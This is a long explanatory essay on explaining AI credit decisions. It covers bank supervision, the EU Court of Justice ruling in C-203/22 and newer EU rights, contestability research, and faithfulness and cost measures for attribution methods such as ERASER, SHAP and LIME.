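In September 2025, the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, published a paper on AI explainability. The paper would let banks use a model that is harder to explain if it performs better and the bank properly assesses and manages the risks. It suggests tighter limits for models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. Under E-23, a guideline on model risk that takes effect on 1 May 2027, Canada's banking supervisor will also expect more control over models that carry more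 risk.

In their 2011 guidance on model risk, US banking regulators asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people who are independent enough to object and influential enough to get the model changed. The guidance set no separate test of explainability, but effective challenge indirectly favours models that a reviewer can understand. Someone reviewing the loan formula could see at once that a clean record counts three times as much for high earners, and ask the bank why.

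These supervisors focus mainly on whether a bank understands and controls its models. A bank could satisfy them and still send a rejected applicant a letter that doesn't explain the decision.

### What the EU Court of Justice requires

In the main European case on explanations, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that CK was not creditworthy enough. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also supplied a score showing that CK's credit standing was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

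An expert for the Vienna court that had to enforce CK's right recommended that the agency disclose the data it used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data would receive the same value. The expert also recommended that the agency list other scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after, so that CK could check the agency's account.

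In its February 2025 judgment in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice held that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that people can understand which of their personal data it used and how (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, press release, 2025). The company must explain this even if the system is complex. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

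The Court also said that it could suffice, for example, to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. For the loan, the bank could write, "You would have received the loan with low debt, or with no missed payments." A bank can produce such a counterfactual explanation even for a black box. The Court left the national court to judge whether this would be enough in CK's case.

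The words "actually applied" effectively require a faithful explanation. If the real calculation differed from the equal weighting the agency had described to CK, the agency would have to explain the difference. A letter that was easy to understand but described a different calculation would not meet the test, although it might well meet the draft ISO/IEC definition of an explanation.

Companies often keep their scoring rules secret, and under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's in each case. A judge might therefore read a bank's formula without the applicant ever seeing it.

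### Two newer rights

The GDPR right that CK used concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person bases on an AI system's output, if the Act classes the system as high-risk and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness. The affected person can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. If a loan officer had refused the loan after seeing the score of 0.50, the applicant could ask what part the score had played.

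Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Those rules are in a different chapter, but Article 86 depends on them because it covers only systems classified as high-risk.

Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive is closer to the loan example because it applies when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether a consumer can repay. The consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their own point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. The right to a review may be more useful to the applicant than the explanation. Member states have had to apply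 the directive since 20 November 2026.

### Whether the available methods fit the law

Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber refer to a "law-XAI translation gap" (XAI is short for explainable AI) in the title of their 2026 systematic review of the EU right to explanation. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) tries to bridge such a gap by ranking explanation methods according to their potential to comply with the AI Act. For the ranking, a legal expert sorted the properties that researchers want explanations to have into requirements, using questions such as who receives the explanation and what it explains.

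The paper also points out that a legal explanation does not have to suit each person. The law may accept one written for a category of people, such as the "average" customer, or one in an official language that the recipient does not speak. NIST's meaningful principle is more demanding because it requires the intended recipient to understand the explanation. A letter could therefore be legally adequate and still leave this applicant confused.

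*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses the example of credit scoring to argue that explanations limited to technical details do not give applicants knowledge they can act on, and that organisations often rely on the language of explainable AI as their only argument for legal compliance. It cites research on tax law in which lawyers found the output of technical methods completely unlike the explanations they were used to. It proposes "justifiable AI" instead. This has some appeal because a lawyer wants to know whether good reasons support a decision, and an attribution such as "debt, 0.10; missed payments, 0.30" does not answer that. The risk is that a justification can be sound even though the system never used it, as the draft ISO/IEC definitions allow.

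### Why an explanation may not show that a refusal was wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contestation. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts a bank's refusal and wants to know what to change, while one who contests it believes the bank made a mistake and needs evidence. Most research on explanations for applicants has been about recourse.

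Their argument depends on what counts as a mistake. Let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay, *p*(*x*) the true share of people with features *x* who repay, and *p̂*(*x*) the model's estimate of that share. The bank lends when *p̂*(*x*) reaches the cut-off, which is 0.60 in the loan example. A refusal is "normatively" wrong if *y* = 1, and "epistemically" wrong if *p*(*x*) reaches the cut-off but *p̂*(*x*) does not. If half of the people with the refused applicant's features repay, the model's estimate of 0.50 is correct and the refusal is epistemically right, but it is still normatively wrong for each person who would have repaid.

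Explanation methods describe how *p̂* responds to different inputs. They contain no information about *p*, so nobody can find an error with them alone. The applicant also needs a belief about the world. Freiesleben and colleagues examine how much each of three such beliefs helps an applicant find an error, assuming the belief is true.

One belief is that very similar people should receive the same decision. The bank's counterfactual explanation tells the applicant that someone with the same income and payment record but low debt would have received the loan, and the neighbour from the earlier example is such a person. If the two of them really are alike in the way that matters, the bank has made at least one mistake, but it may have been the loan to the neighbour. Two possible sets of facts show the difficulty:

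| | Model's estimate | Decision | True share who repay, case A | True share who repay, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 0.50 | Refuse | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Neighbour | 0.60 | Lend | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The refusal is right in case A, where the bank should not have lent to the neighbour, and wrong in case B. The model gives the same explanation in both cases, so the applicant cannot use it to tell which case is real. The belief may also be false, because a lender can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, however similar they are otherwise.

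Another belief is that a feature should always push the score in one direction. Suppose LIME gives the size of the loan a positive weight, so that asking for more appears to raise the applicant's score, contrary to common sense. The weight may be an error in LIME's approximation. To rule that out, the paper requires the approximation's average squared error to be smaller than the variation that the suspicious feature contributes to the approximation. Even then, it follows only that some of the model's estimates for similar applications are wrong. If the model gives 0.40 for a small loan and 0.45 for a large one, at least one number must be wrong, but the bank might be right to refuse both. This is weaker than the result for counterfactual explanations, which established that some decision was wrong.

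The third belief is that certain facts are sufficient reason for a decision. The matching method, Anchors, looks for conditions under which the model's decision almost never changes in similar cases. For the refused applicant, "high debt and missed payments" is an anchor because the model refuses everyone who has both. An applicant who thinks a high income is reason enough to lend has found a conflict. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this conflict too shows only that there is a mistake somewhere nearby, provided the two sets of conditions overlap enough.

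The third step is less convincing than the other two. If a high income were sufficient reason to lend, and the bank's records were correct, this refusal would be wrong, and the applicant could know that without seeing an anchor. But this supports the paper's wider point, because the applicant's conclusion would rest on the belief that a high income is sufficient, not on the explanation.

In a footnote, the paper also considers a version of Shapley values, which attribute a prediction to features by averaging each feature's effect over every order in which features could be added. It objects that the method relies heavily on predictions for people very different from the applicant, so it cannot reliably reveal even that the model is inaccurate for people similar to the applicant.

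### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should matter more to a bank that takes its own principles seriously. The first is disagreement among equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start it, and different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but make different predictions for the same person. Suppose the bank trained 100 such models and 30 of them would approve the applicant's loan. Then 70 models are wrong if the bank should lend, and 30 are wrong if it should refuse, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person.

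That figure shows that this refusal depended partly on chance, but not that it was wrong, since the 70 models that refuse may be correct. The paper proposes that the bank report the disagreement to the applicant, but the theorem behind the figure does not establish how much disagreement should lead the bank to change its decision.

The applicant has a stronger case if the data are incorrect. If the missed payments belonged to someone else with the same name, the applicant's true score is 0.80, or 0.90 if the debt is also an error, and either is enough for the loan. This argument assumes that the model is correct, but the bank can hardly deny that while relying on it. The paper recommends letting people see the data about them and try other entries in the model. The Court of Justice has confirmed that the GDPR already gives people a right to check whether their data are correct, separate from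 their right to an explanation.

The other kind of evidence comes from outside the model. A student flagged for cheating by a program can produce drafts and handwritten notes, and a loan applicant might show a new employment contract. Even if the model is generally right about people with the same recorded features, it may be wrong about that student or applicant.

One reply to the claim that ordinary explanations are not enough is that they can tell an applicant where to look for a mistake. Someone who learns that a clean record would have secured the loan has good reason to check the bank's record of missed payments, which they would not think to do if the letter gave only the score. The paper makes a similar concession, that signs of a nearby error may be a starting point for a challenge. This also fits the Court's reasoning, which treats understanding the decision as a condition for contesting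 it but does not require the explanation to prove a mistake.

The other reply is that people can contest a decision for reasons unrelated to whether they would repay. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside challenges to the bank's norms. If a faithful explanation showed that the model had lowered an applicant's score because of their ethnicity, the applicant could object that this was unlawful discrimination without first showing that the prediction was inaccurate.

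## How to measure whether an explanation is comprehensive

"Comprehensive" can mean that a model is thoroughly tested or that it is fully explained. Thorough testing is easier to check, because auditors can compare the cases an organisation tested the model on with the cases it will be used on. Researchers have judged how much an explanation covers by running experiments with people, devising scores that involve removing parts of the input, and setting mathematical conditions on attributions. These methods often rank explanations differently.

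### Testing the model

The bank can test its loan formula on all eight kinds of applicant, but most models have far too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have to choose which cases to try. A claim of comprehensive testing therefore means little without a list of the cases and the reasons for choosing them.

*Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, Gill and Schmidt, 2019) recommends using explanations to understand a model, and debugging and discrimination tests to decide whether to trust it. In its example, an attribution method showed that a model for predicting credit card defaults relied too heavily on each customer's most recent repayment status. An analysis of the model's errors showed that, as a result, it often missed defaults by people who had just paid on time and often wrongly predicted defaults by people who had recently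 paid late. The model was explainable but probably not trustworthy. Conversely, financial companies trusted neural networks to detect fraud years before reliable ways of explaining them were widely available.

### The whole truth and nothing but the truth

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, borrowed the terms "soundness" and "completeness" from formal logic to describe explanations. An explanation is sound to the extent that everything in it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it describes all of the system ("the whole truth"). A letter that gave the refused applicant's income as the reason would be unsound, while one that mentioned only the missed payments would be sound but incomplete.

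KInIT's *Components and Properties of Good Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models' Decisions* gives examples from image recognition. A heat map that highlights a few clear patches of a parrot is easy to read, but it is incomplete if the parrot's head also contributed to the classification but is not highlighted. An explanation can become unsound when a program saves computing time by deleting a large block of the image at once. The program may then attribute the effect to every part of the block, including parts that had no effect.

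Kulesza and colleagues tested how soundness and completeness affect understanding. They built a music recommender that found people with similar tastes among about 200,000 users of the site Last.fm. It selected artists those people listened to, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to the recommendations, read explanations on paper and said why they thought the system had chosen each song. The researchers counted correct statements, subtracted incorrect ones and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10.

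| Soundness and completeness | Account of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | Sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Three of the four best scores |
| Both medium | One simplified tree | 10 | No | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| High soundness, low completeness | Sample of the real trees | 5 | No | Among the worst scores |
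| Low soundness, high completeness | A rule with one feature | 15 | Yes | Second-best average |

The fullest version worked best, although even its best reader scored only 8.4. The researchers had expected it to overwhelm people and the medium version to be the best compromise. Completeness seemed to help more than soundness. The detailed trees often confused people who received the sound but incomplete version, while those who received the complete but unsound version understood more but gave the three lowest ratings for trust.

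Each group had only four or five people, so these results are suggestive at most. The study made explanations more complete by adding particular kinds of information, which were not equally useful. The overview of the process seemed to help, but only two participants mentioned the system's stated confidence in its choices. An organisation that wants more complete explanations should therefore consider which information to add as well as how much.

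The participants were also poor judges of completeness. When asked separately whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important, they gave ratings that differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. People who received complete but unsound explanations wrongly rated them as incomplete too. A bank is therefore unlikely to learn from applicants whether its letters are complete, and would have to check the letters against the model.

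### Removing what the explanation names

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed a simple check of this kind for models that classify text. Their benchmark contains seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support the correct answer. The explanations it tests are rationales, which are selections of words from the input. If the model really relied on those words, its confidence should fall when they are missing, and should hold up when they are all that remains. This gives two scores:

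comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here x is the full input, r is the rationale, and m is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. A high comprehensiveness score is good, but for sufficiency, despite the name, a low score is good because it means that the model lost little confidence.

The scores also work for the loan model if removing a feature means setting it to 0. Suppose an applicant with all three advantages scores 0.90, and the explanation lists income and payment record. Without those two features the output is 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.50. With only those two it is 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.10.

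| Features named | Output without them | Comprehensiveness | Output with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Debt and payment record | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Income and debt | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Income and payment record | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 |

Comprehensiveness alone cannot distinguish "income and debt" from "income and payment record", but sufficiency can. An explanation that names everything scores best on both measures, so only explanations of similar length can be compared fairly. DeYoung and colleagues address this by ranking the words by importance, removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn, and averaging the drops in the model's confidence.

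On movie reviews, this average was 0.19 when LIME ranked the words and 0.06 when the ranking was random. It was 0.13 when the words were ranked by attention weights, which a neural network computes to combine information from different words. Attention agreed better than LIME with the passages that people had marked, so its ranking was more plausible but less faithful by this measure. LIME may have had an advantage because, like the measure, it works by changing the input and observing the output. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that their measures were the best possible, and said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question.

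*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose another bank's model starts at 0.30, adds 0.40 for anyone who has savings, a guarantor or both, and adds 0.10 for a clean record. An applicant with all three scores 0.80. The explanation "savings" has a comprehensiveness of 0, because without savings the guarantor still secures the 0.40. "Clean record" has a comprehensiveness of 0.10, so it ranks higher. Sufficiency reverses the order, because it favours the explanation that, on its own, gives a score closer to 0.80. Savings alone would give 0.70, a drop of 0.10, while a clean record alone would give 0.40, a drop of 0.40.

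Comprehensiveness can thus miss an important reason when another reason supports the same output. Language models pose a similar problem. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes selected sentences from a model's input and checks whether the new output still supports the original statement. Removing them has a limited effect whichever method selects them, because the model can write plausible text from what it learned in training.

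### Making the shares add up

Attribution requires a rule for dividing joint effects among features. For the applicant with all three advantages, removing income alone lowers the output by 0.40, removing low debt alone by 0.10, and removing the clean record alone by 0.30. These sum to 0.80, but removing all three together lowers the output by only 0.60. The extra 0.20 comes from counting the last term of the formula twice, since it disappears when either income or the clean record is removed. Adding each advantage separately to an applicant with none leaves that term out.

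Shapley values, which come from the part of game theory that deals with sharing costs among players, solve this by averaging each feature's effect over every order in which features could be added. The formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include feature i. Here n is the total number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the n features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

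Income has four such sets. It adds 0.20 when no other feature is present, 0.20 when only low debt is present, 0.40 when only a clean record is present and 0.40 when both are. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the weighted sum is 0.30.

| Feature | Added to an applicant with no advantages | Removed from an applicant with all three | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
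| Low debt | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Clean record | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made Shapley values popular for explaining models with a method called SHAP. They list three conditions for an attribution that adds up separate effects:

- Local accuracy: the shares and a starting value add up to the model's output.
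- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a share of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its share does not fall.

Only Shapley values meet all three. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) sets out the proof in detail.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the Integrated Gradients method, calls the adding-up condition completeness. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes that it is also called efficiency. Exact Shapley values are efficient in this sense, but they are slow to compute for models with many features.

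Only one attribution meets the conditions, but it depends on what we decide it means for a feature to be absent. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that different decisions lead to very different attributions. The loan example used the value 0. If the bank instead compared this applicant with the average over all eight kinds of applicant, assuming they are equally common, the starting value would be 0.55. The Shapley values would then be 0.175 for income, 0.05 for debt and 0.125 for payment record. These also add up correctly, to 0.35, which is the difference between this applicant's score and the new starting value.

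Another version of SHAP fills in absent features with the values that usually accompany the known ones. This can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. In the earlier example, where people had expensive phones exactly when they had high incomes, phone ownership would receive the same share as income. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model of diabetes progression that did not use seven of its ten variables. This version of SHAP still gave shares to those seven. They prefer to replace absent features with fixed values from a chosen baseline, as in the loan calculation, because unused features then get zero.

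### Why adding up is not enough

An attribution that adds up can still leave out most of what a model does. Consider a simpler formula for loans:

chance of repayment = 0.30 + 0.30*I* + 0.10*D* + 0.20*M*

For an applicant with all three advantages, it gives the same output (0.90) and the same Shapley values as the bank's formula. But it gives the refused applicant 0.60, which is enough for a loan. A reader can't tell from the three Shapley values that the bank's formula makes a clean record worth more to high earners, so the values are "complete" in the technical sense but not in Kulesza's.

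*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result about attributions that are complete and linear. Complete attributions add up. Linear means that if a model adds separate effects, each feature's share is the same as if it were the only feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. The theorem covers features that can take many values, so it does not apply to the bank's yes-or-no features, but it would apply to a model that used the amount of an applicant's savings.

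Suppose savings are the only feature, and a model gives a score of 0.30 to an applicant with no savings and 0.60 to one with €50,000. A complete attribution must assign the 0.30 difference to savings. In one model, the score may rise steadily with savings. In another, it may rise to 0.70 at €40,000 and then fall, reaching 0.60 at €50,000 and 0.50 at €60,000. Both models produce the same attribution, but saving another €10,000 would raise the applicant's score under the first and lower it under the second.

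The theorem states the consequence for anyone who tries to infer the direction from the attribution alone. Suppose a user follows some rule for deciding whether the score is rising or falling. Let specificity be the rule's lowest chance of being right about any model with the rising pattern, and sensitivity its lowest chance of being right about any model with the falling pattern. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

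Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit. Always answering "rising" gives 1 and 0, which also reaches it. No rule can do better if the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, such as neural networks of reasonable complexity.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for models trained on real data. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and methods that measure the model's rate of change did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but were no better than chance on images.

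Despite this result, Shapley values still correctly divide the difference between an output and a baseline, and for a purely linear model they also show what a change would do. But it is a mistake to read a positive share as advice to increase the feature. To learn the effect of changing a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and observing the output. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs of a model are enough to detect over 90% of cases in which any of ten features matters, with no false alarms, as long as the output cannot change faster than a known rate.

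Features that nearly duplicate each other create a further difficulty. If a bank recorded both salary and taxable income, two training runs might produce equally accurate models, one relying more on salary and the other more on taxable income. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its experiments with two equally influential features, their order flipped between models about half the time.

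Some researchers also compare explanations by scoring how well their attributions add up. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods that satisfy this condition by design pass the test trivially. A good score then shows only which kind of method produced the explanation.

### Inputs that nobody would submit

Scores that rely on removing parts of the input have a different weakness. Deleting the most important words from a movie review leaves text unlike the normal reviews the model was trained on, so its prediction may change because the text is damaged rather than because evidence is missing. The loan model doesn't have this problem, since an applicant without a high income is still a realistic applicant.

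Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, used this weakness to raise the ERASER scores without improving any explanation. They trained a detector to tell whether a text was complete, had its explanation removed, or consisted of the explanation alone. They then built a wrapper that returns the original model's output for complete texts, so the predictions and explanations stay the same. The wrapper sets the probability of the original answer to 0 when the explanation has been removed, which gives the highest possible comprehensiveness, and to 1 when the text is the explanation alone, which gives the best possible sufficiency.

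Suppose a model is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and 40% confident once the explanation is removed. Comprehensiveness is 0.30. The wrapper raises it to 0.70 by replacing the 40% with zero. The effect on real movie reviews was just as large:

| How the explanation was chosen | Comprehensiveness, original model | Comprehensiveness with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
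| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, randomly chosen words scored higher than LIME's words did without it.

The two systems treat complete reviews alike, and nobody would normally submit a review with its most important tenth missing. The wrapped system may count as a different model that really does react strongly to the missing words, but the difference between 0.18 and 0.89 describes behaviour that users would not normally encounter. The experiment is not evidence that anyone has inflated a published score, but a developer who chose models for their high scores might end up with one that reacts badly to damaged text rather than one with better explanations.

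### Repairs and newer scores

One remedy is to remove the important words from the training texts as well and retrain the model, so that its training data also includes incomplete texts. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining. Another remedy is to include randomly shortened texts in the original training. The same model can then be used and tested, but a bank could not apply this method to a model it had already trained.

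A third proposal, EVAL-X, uses a separate model trained on incomplete texts to judge whether the selected words support the right answer. It is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the prediction, for example by selecting a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. Hsia and colleagues tested it with explanations made by selecting the ten words in each review that were most typical of the predicted answer, without examining how the model being explained had used them. EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy on those words, close enough to the 92.5% for complete reviews that it did not flag the explanations.

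*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) studies "soft" scores, which Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024. These scores blank out words at random, with probabilities set by each word's attribution, instead of deleting a fixed list of words. For comprehensiveness, a word with an attribution of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being blanked out. The score then measures how much the language model's probabilities for the next word change. Random blanking is meant to damage the text less abruptly, although the model still receives text with gaps.

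Huang and Chan found that soft scores can favour a method because its attributions are larger. Suppose one method gives four words attributions of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and another gives each word half as much. The methods agree on the words' relative importance, but soft scoring removes two words on average for the first and only one for the second, so the first will usually seem more comprehensive. Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's attributions to a power chosen to give all methods the same average. Here, a power of about 0.49 would raise the second method's average to 0.5, matching the first. They then repeat the comparison at different averages. In tests on Llama and Mistral language models, their own attribution method did well on the corrected comprehensiveness score, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency.

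Researchers still use the original ERASER scores despite these problems. *CID* (2025) applies them to tabular data on diabetes and heart disease, where its proposed method scores as more faithful than LIME and SHAP. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses them to study how removing attention layers from language models affects explanations. It averages over the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of words, so its results are not directly comparable with those in *ERASER*. The direction of the scores also varies between papers. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, while *Sentence-Level Attribution* treats low comprehensiveness as desirable.

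### Choosing a score

Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers should expect several faithfulness scores, because "faithful" does not specify which changes to the input to try, what response from the model would support the explanation, or how to combine the results. They recommend justifying these decisions by the explanation's purpose and the rules that apply to it.

The choice of changes can matter even within one score. Infidelity, another measure that they examine, uses an attribution to predict how much the output will fall when features are removed, and averages the squared errors. For the applicant with all three advantages, the result depends on which removals count:

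| Attribution for income, debt and payment record | Error when removing one feature at a time | Error over all seven possible removals |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of single removals: 0.40, 0.10, 0.30 | 0 | 0.0114 |
| Shapley values: 0.30, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.0067 | 0.0057 |

Removing one feature at a time gives better numbers for applicants who want to know the effect of changing one thing. Shapley values are not exact, but they are closer overall for an auditor who wants to know how the features work in combination.

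Shanklin and colleagues apply their approach to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The law requires only a list of "principal reasons", not everything that affected the score. They examine a US bank's proposal to choose the reasons by their average Shapley value, comparing notices of the same length. They conclude that the purpose and rules of the notices justify some of the decisions in this procedure but leave others open.

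The choice of comparison can change the reason the bank gives the refused applicant. If the notice had room for only one reason, the bank would cite missed payments when comparing this person with the ideal applicant, but debt when comparing them with the neighbour. Both attributions add up exactly, so the bank would have to justify its choice of comparison in some other way.

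## What efficiency means and what explanations cost

Most methods for producing or checking an explanation run the model again with some of its inputs changed. Each run takes time and energy beyond what the original prediction used, and the person who receives the explanation then has to spend time reading it. Writers on efficiency have usually considered only one of these demands. Zoldi meant mainly the resources needed to run a model, while Rüping meant the time it takes to make one understandable.

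### Running the model

In an article for TechTarget, Zoldi advised developers to start with the system the model will run on and find out its limits on data, storage, software and latency (the delay before an answer arrives). The model must process a certain number of transactions per second within the permitted delay. He thought nobody should begin building a model without this information, and said the biggest problem he saw in companies was models they could not put into operation.

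The loan formula would meet almost any such limit, because it needs only five multiplications and four additions. A model that had to retrieve ten years of an applicant's bank transactions might fail, even if its arithmetic were just as quick.

Zoldi was concerned with what a company needs, while Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues argued in *Green AI* (2019) that researchers should report efficiency alongside accuracy for everyone's benefit. They wanted to limit carbon emissions and to let a student with a laptop do publishable research. They cited an estimate that the computation used to train leading models had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They also sampled 60 papers from three major conferences and found that 75% to 90% of those from each conference aimed mainly to improve accuracy.

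They summarised the cost of a research result, R, as:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

E is the amount of computation needed to process one example, D is the number of training examples, and H is the number of experiments with different settings. For the bank, D would be the number of past loans. After training, the model uses roughly E for each new applicant. It uses that amount again every time an explanation method runs it, so a model that takes little computation to run usually takes little to explain.

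Schwartz and colleagues compared five ways to measure these costs:

| Measure | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions | Directly measures the harm | Depends on the local electricity supply |
| Electricity | Does not depend on place or time | Depends on the hardware |
| Running time | A faster model does less work, other things being equal | Depends on the hardware and on what else it is doing |
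| Number of parameters | Same on any hardware, and closely related to memory use | Models of equal size can do different amounts of work |
| Arithmetic operations | Same on any hardware, and closely related to running time | Ignores memory, and depends on how someone wrote the program |

They recommended counting arithmetic operations, which gives the loan formula a cost of nine.

More researchers now measure energy directly, but their figures are hard to compare because they cover different equipment. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy that AI systems use per task. Google, for example, measured 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text request to its Gemini assistant when it included the whole server, idle machines and cooling, but only 0.10 when it counted just the active AI chips. Bahi adjusted the estimates to cover the same equipment as far as possible.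 The reference values are 0.0023 watt-hours for classifying a text, 0.34 for a short chatbot answer and 4.7 for an answer that involves extended reasoning. The last figure is the least certain, because nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single modelling study.

A bank that asked a chatbot to assess applications might therefore use about 150 times as much energy as one that used a small text classifier. Model size is not always a good guide to energy use, however. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), a language model with only 0.8 billion parameters used about ten times as much energy per request as similar models, because by default it wrote out its reasoning before answering. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) compared one model with and without this reasoning on competition mathematics problems. With reasoning, the model wrote 75% more text and used 76% more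 energy per problem. The energy per token, the small unit of text that these models produce, hardly changed.

### The price of exact Shapley values

Exact Shapley values are the standard example of an explanation that takes a lot of computation, because the formula uses the model's output for every subset of the features. With three features there are 2³ = 8 subsets, and for an applicant with all three advantages, the eight rows of the loan table give these outputs.

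Each additional feature doubles the number of subsets. Thirty features have about 1.07 billion subsets, so explaining one decision by running the model once on each would take about 12.4 days at one millisecond per run. With forty features, it would take almost 35 years.

### Sampling

One way to avoid this is to test only some of the subsets or orders. For the applicant with all three advantages, income adds 0.20 when it comes before the clean record in the order and 0.40 when it comes after, so its exact share is the average, 0.30. If a computer drew ten orders at random and income came after the clean record in seven of them, the estimate would be 0.34.

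The typical error in this example is 0.10/√k, where k is the number of orders drawn. It is about 0.01 with 100 orders and 0.001 with 10,000, so reducing the error tenfold requires a hundred times as many orders. For a model with thirty features, 100 orders would take about 3,000 runs, or three seconds at the earlier speed. The bank gives up some accuracy and some consistency, since two applicants with identical records could receive slightly different numbers.

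KernelSHAP, the sampling method that Lundberg and Lee proposed, draws subsets of features and finds the shares that best fit the model's outputs for them. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) tested it on data about news articles, incomes and bankruptcies. KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per explanation to match the accuracy of their own method, while the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. The bankruptcy data had 96 features, too many for an exact calculation over all subsets.

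### TreeSHAP

Another way is to use the model's structure. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the features and ends at a "leaf", which contains the prediction. Many of the most accurate models for tabular data add up the predictions of hundreds of such trees. If a tree sends every applicant with a low income directly to one leaf, debt and payment record don't affect the tree's prediction for them, so a program can handle all the subsets of those two features together.

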